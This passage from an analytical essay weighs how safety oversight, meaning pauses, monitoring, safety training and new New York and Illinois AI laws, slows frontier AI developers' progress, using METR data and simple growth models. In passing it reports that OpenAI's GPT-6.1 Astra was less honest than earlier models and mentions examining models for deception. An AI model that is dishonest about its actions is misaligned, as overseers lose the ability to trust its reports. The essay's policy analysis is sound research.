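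Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more credit in an interview published on November 29. He described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true if AI's help made up for slower gains elsewhere, or if its contribution grew during the autumn. The October report deserves more weight than a general remark in an interview because it rests on a measured trend.

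At Anthropic, by contrast, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, but outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted the reasons.

More computing power can look like faster research. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested that an unusually large increase in training computing power might help explain an earlier jump in Anthropic's results. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it was a much larger model. Such an increase in computing power brings future progress forward but is hard to repeat.

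Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a simple model of how the inputs combine. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment. In the model, capability depends on training computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Researchers improve efficiency by combining their labor with computing power for experiments, and if the two matter equally,

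speed of efficiency gains ∝ √(labor × experiment computing power).

Doubling the speed of progress takes four times as much labor if computing power stays the same. Cotra estimates that AI must have multiplied effective research labor at Anthropic by between four and ten to double overall progress.

The square root also reduces how much oversight slows efficiency gains. If safety work took 10% of a developer's research labor, those gains would slow by about 5%. In the earlier example based on OpenAI's figures, monitoring added 10% to total computing needs. A developer with a fixed number of computers would then have about 9% less computing power for everything else, which would also slow efficiency gains by about 5%. Overall progress would slow by less if the developer kept training its largest models on schedule, because efficiency gains are only one part of that progress.

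These figures depend on labor and computing power being partial substitutes. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that Anthropic's doubled pace rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power will hold research back, but that a shortage could still develop later. If it did, taking researchers off capability work would slow progress less than the square root implies, and using their computing power for monitoring would slow it more.

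The same rule could therefore slow some developers more than others. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capability research would have little effect on progress at a company where AI barely speeds up research, and more at one where AI has doubled the pace. If computing power is the main limit, a pause slows progress little so long as researchers can use the computers for other experiments. By this reasoning, OpenAI's September pause slowed progress more than a typical pause would, because it stopped both the training of its most capable models and their use of tools.

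OpenAI expects research to speed up less than the activity of its AI agents. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) described agents that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. When human decisions are the bottleneck, a slow safety review delays all the work that depends on it, but extra checks on the agents' routine work may not slow research at all.

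### Pressure from rivals, employees and founders

Much of the corporate research focuses on takeover pressure, which the leading AI developers hardly face. They face more pressure from competitors. A developer that falls behind can lose customers, investors and staff within months, long before a hostile buyer could win control of an ordinary company's board.

Stein's model still applies if we replace the threat of a takeover with the threat that customers and investors will leave for a rival. They can see an AI model's test scores and release date, but they can't easily see how well the developer has secured its computers or examined the model for deception. Managers who fear a temporary lag then have a reason to cut this safety work first. Outside assessors could reduce that temptation by making the work visible to customers and investors. Common rules could also reduce it, since rivals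 would have to do the same work.

Employees can also undo a decision by leaving, as OpenAI's board learned in 2023. A safety committee that loses the confidence of researchers may therefore have less power than its formal authority suggests. But researchers who care about safety can also make it harder for managers to ignore a committee.

At two other large developers, the founders are the main check on managers. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, holds a majority of its votes, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. Outside shareholders cannot remove directors at either company against the founders' wishes, so a majority voting law changes little there. The stock exchanges' rule on independent boards also exempted companies in which one person or group held most of the votes, so the patent gains after 2002 came from companies without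 a majority holder.

Founder control removes the fear of dismissal that makes managers avoid exploration, so it should favor capability progress. But a safety committee then lasts only as long as the founders want it. Findings about shareholder pressure are little help in predicting how Meta or Alphabet, which their founders control, would respond to safety oversight. A law that binds the company regardless of what its founders want is more like the regulation of aircraft and medical devices.

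### What a delay does to task length

METR's main measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If a restraint puts a developer *L* months behind where it would have been, its task length at any given date is lower by

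1 − 2^(−*L*/3.6).

A six-week delay is about 1.38 months. If the whole delay passes through to capability, the formula gives a loss of 23%.

| Hypothetical restraint | Time lost | Task length at a given date |
|---|---|---|
| 11-day pause, fully passed through | 11 days | 7% lower |
| Six-week delay, fully passed through | 42 days | 23% lower |
| Six-week delay, 6% passed through | 2.5 days | 2% lower |
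| 5% slower progress, after one year | 18 days | 11% lower |
| 5% slower progress, after two years | 37 days | 21% lower |

These figures are illustrations, not estimates of the loss from any actual pause. The first two rows assume that all progress stopped, which did not happen at OpenAI or Anthropic. The third row uses the share of the delay that passed through in the AI Futures Project's simulation. Pass-through matters more here than the length of the pause, since changing it alone reduces the loss for a six-week delay from 23% to 2%.

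The delay from a 5% slowdown accumulates, and after about two years and four months it exceeds the delay from a pause that holds up progress for a full six weeks. Permanent requirements such as monitoring therefore deserve at least as much scrutiny as the pauses that attract headlines, even though monitoring adds little delay each day.

The percentages also depend on the pace of progress. A full six-week delay would leave task length 41% lower if task length doubles every 1.8 months, and 8% lower if it doubles every year. The developer is six weeks behind in both cases, so days are a better unit than percentages for comparing the delay from oversight across companies or years.

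There is some reason to think that models are improving more slowly at everyday research than at METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For September 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. The gap does not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because internal work is messier than a test and the tasks differ. But it does make a 23% loss in task length a poor guide to how much less useful a delayed model would be.

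### Safety training and model ability

Safety training changes the model itself, for example by teaching it to refuse dangerous requests or to be honest about its actions. A developer can do this without an overseer, and an overseer can stop a project without requiring safety training. Any ability a model loses in safety training is therefore a separate drawback from the delay that oversight causes.

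How much reasoning ability a model loses to safety training seems to depend on the method. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, found that safety training made models worse at reasoning when it followed their reasoning training. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, got a much smaller loss using 1,000 carefully chosen examples that included reasoning about safety rules. Safety scores improved by an average of 40%, while reasoning scores fell by 1.1%. Both groups used open models far smaller than the leading ones, so the loss in frontier models could be quite different.

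OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than earlier models but less honest. It also differed from them in many other ways, so this is not evidence that more safety training would have made it less able. An agent that reports its work honestly and asks before taking a risky step may also be worth more to a customer than its test scores suggest. Neither the small experiments nor this case shows that safety training raises a model's general ability.

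### State AI laws as future experiments

New state laws will change safety oversight directly, which none of the shareholder reforms did. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

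New York's $500 million revenue threshold is probably unsuitable for a regression discontinuity, which would compare developers just below the threshold with those just above it. Very few companies build frontier models, and the leading ones earn many times $500 million. A successful developer would also soon leave the comparison group. One with $400 million in revenue that doubles every year would cross the threshold in about four months.

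Researchers could compare states to study takeover laws because each law covered only companies incorporated in that state. New York's law can cover a national developer that offers its models there, wherever it is incorporated, so the same comparison would not work. That leaves smaller developers and foreign ones that do not operate in New York as comparison groups, and both differ from the leading US companies in much more than oversight.

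Even with a perfect comparison group, the small number of developers would be a problem. If the law covered three developers and left out three similar ones, the covered developers would be the three slowest by chance one time in 20, because there are only 20 ways to choose three developers from six. The law's effect may also be small compared with ordinary variation. On METR's trend, if a developer releases a model every two months, the length of tasks its models can complete grows by about 47% with each release, so moving one release by 18 days could hide a year of 5% slower progress or look like one.

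The Illinois audits offer the best opportunity for research because they begin a year after the law's other requirements. Researchers could compare each developer's progress in 2027 and 2028, but AI research changes too quickly for a simple before-and-after comparison to be reliable. It would be more useful for auditors to record when the developer planned to start a training run, when it started, what the reviewers asked for, and how the developer used its computers in the meantime. With confidential records from several developers, researchers could directly estimate pass-through, which the delay arithmetic has to assume.

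The laws could also change what developers promise. California's law, in force since January 2026, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A developer can reduce its risk of a fine by making vaguer commitments, which would leave auditors with less to check and researchers with less protection when they follow the rules. Researchers studying these laws should therefore track the wording of the frameworks as well as the pace of AI progress.
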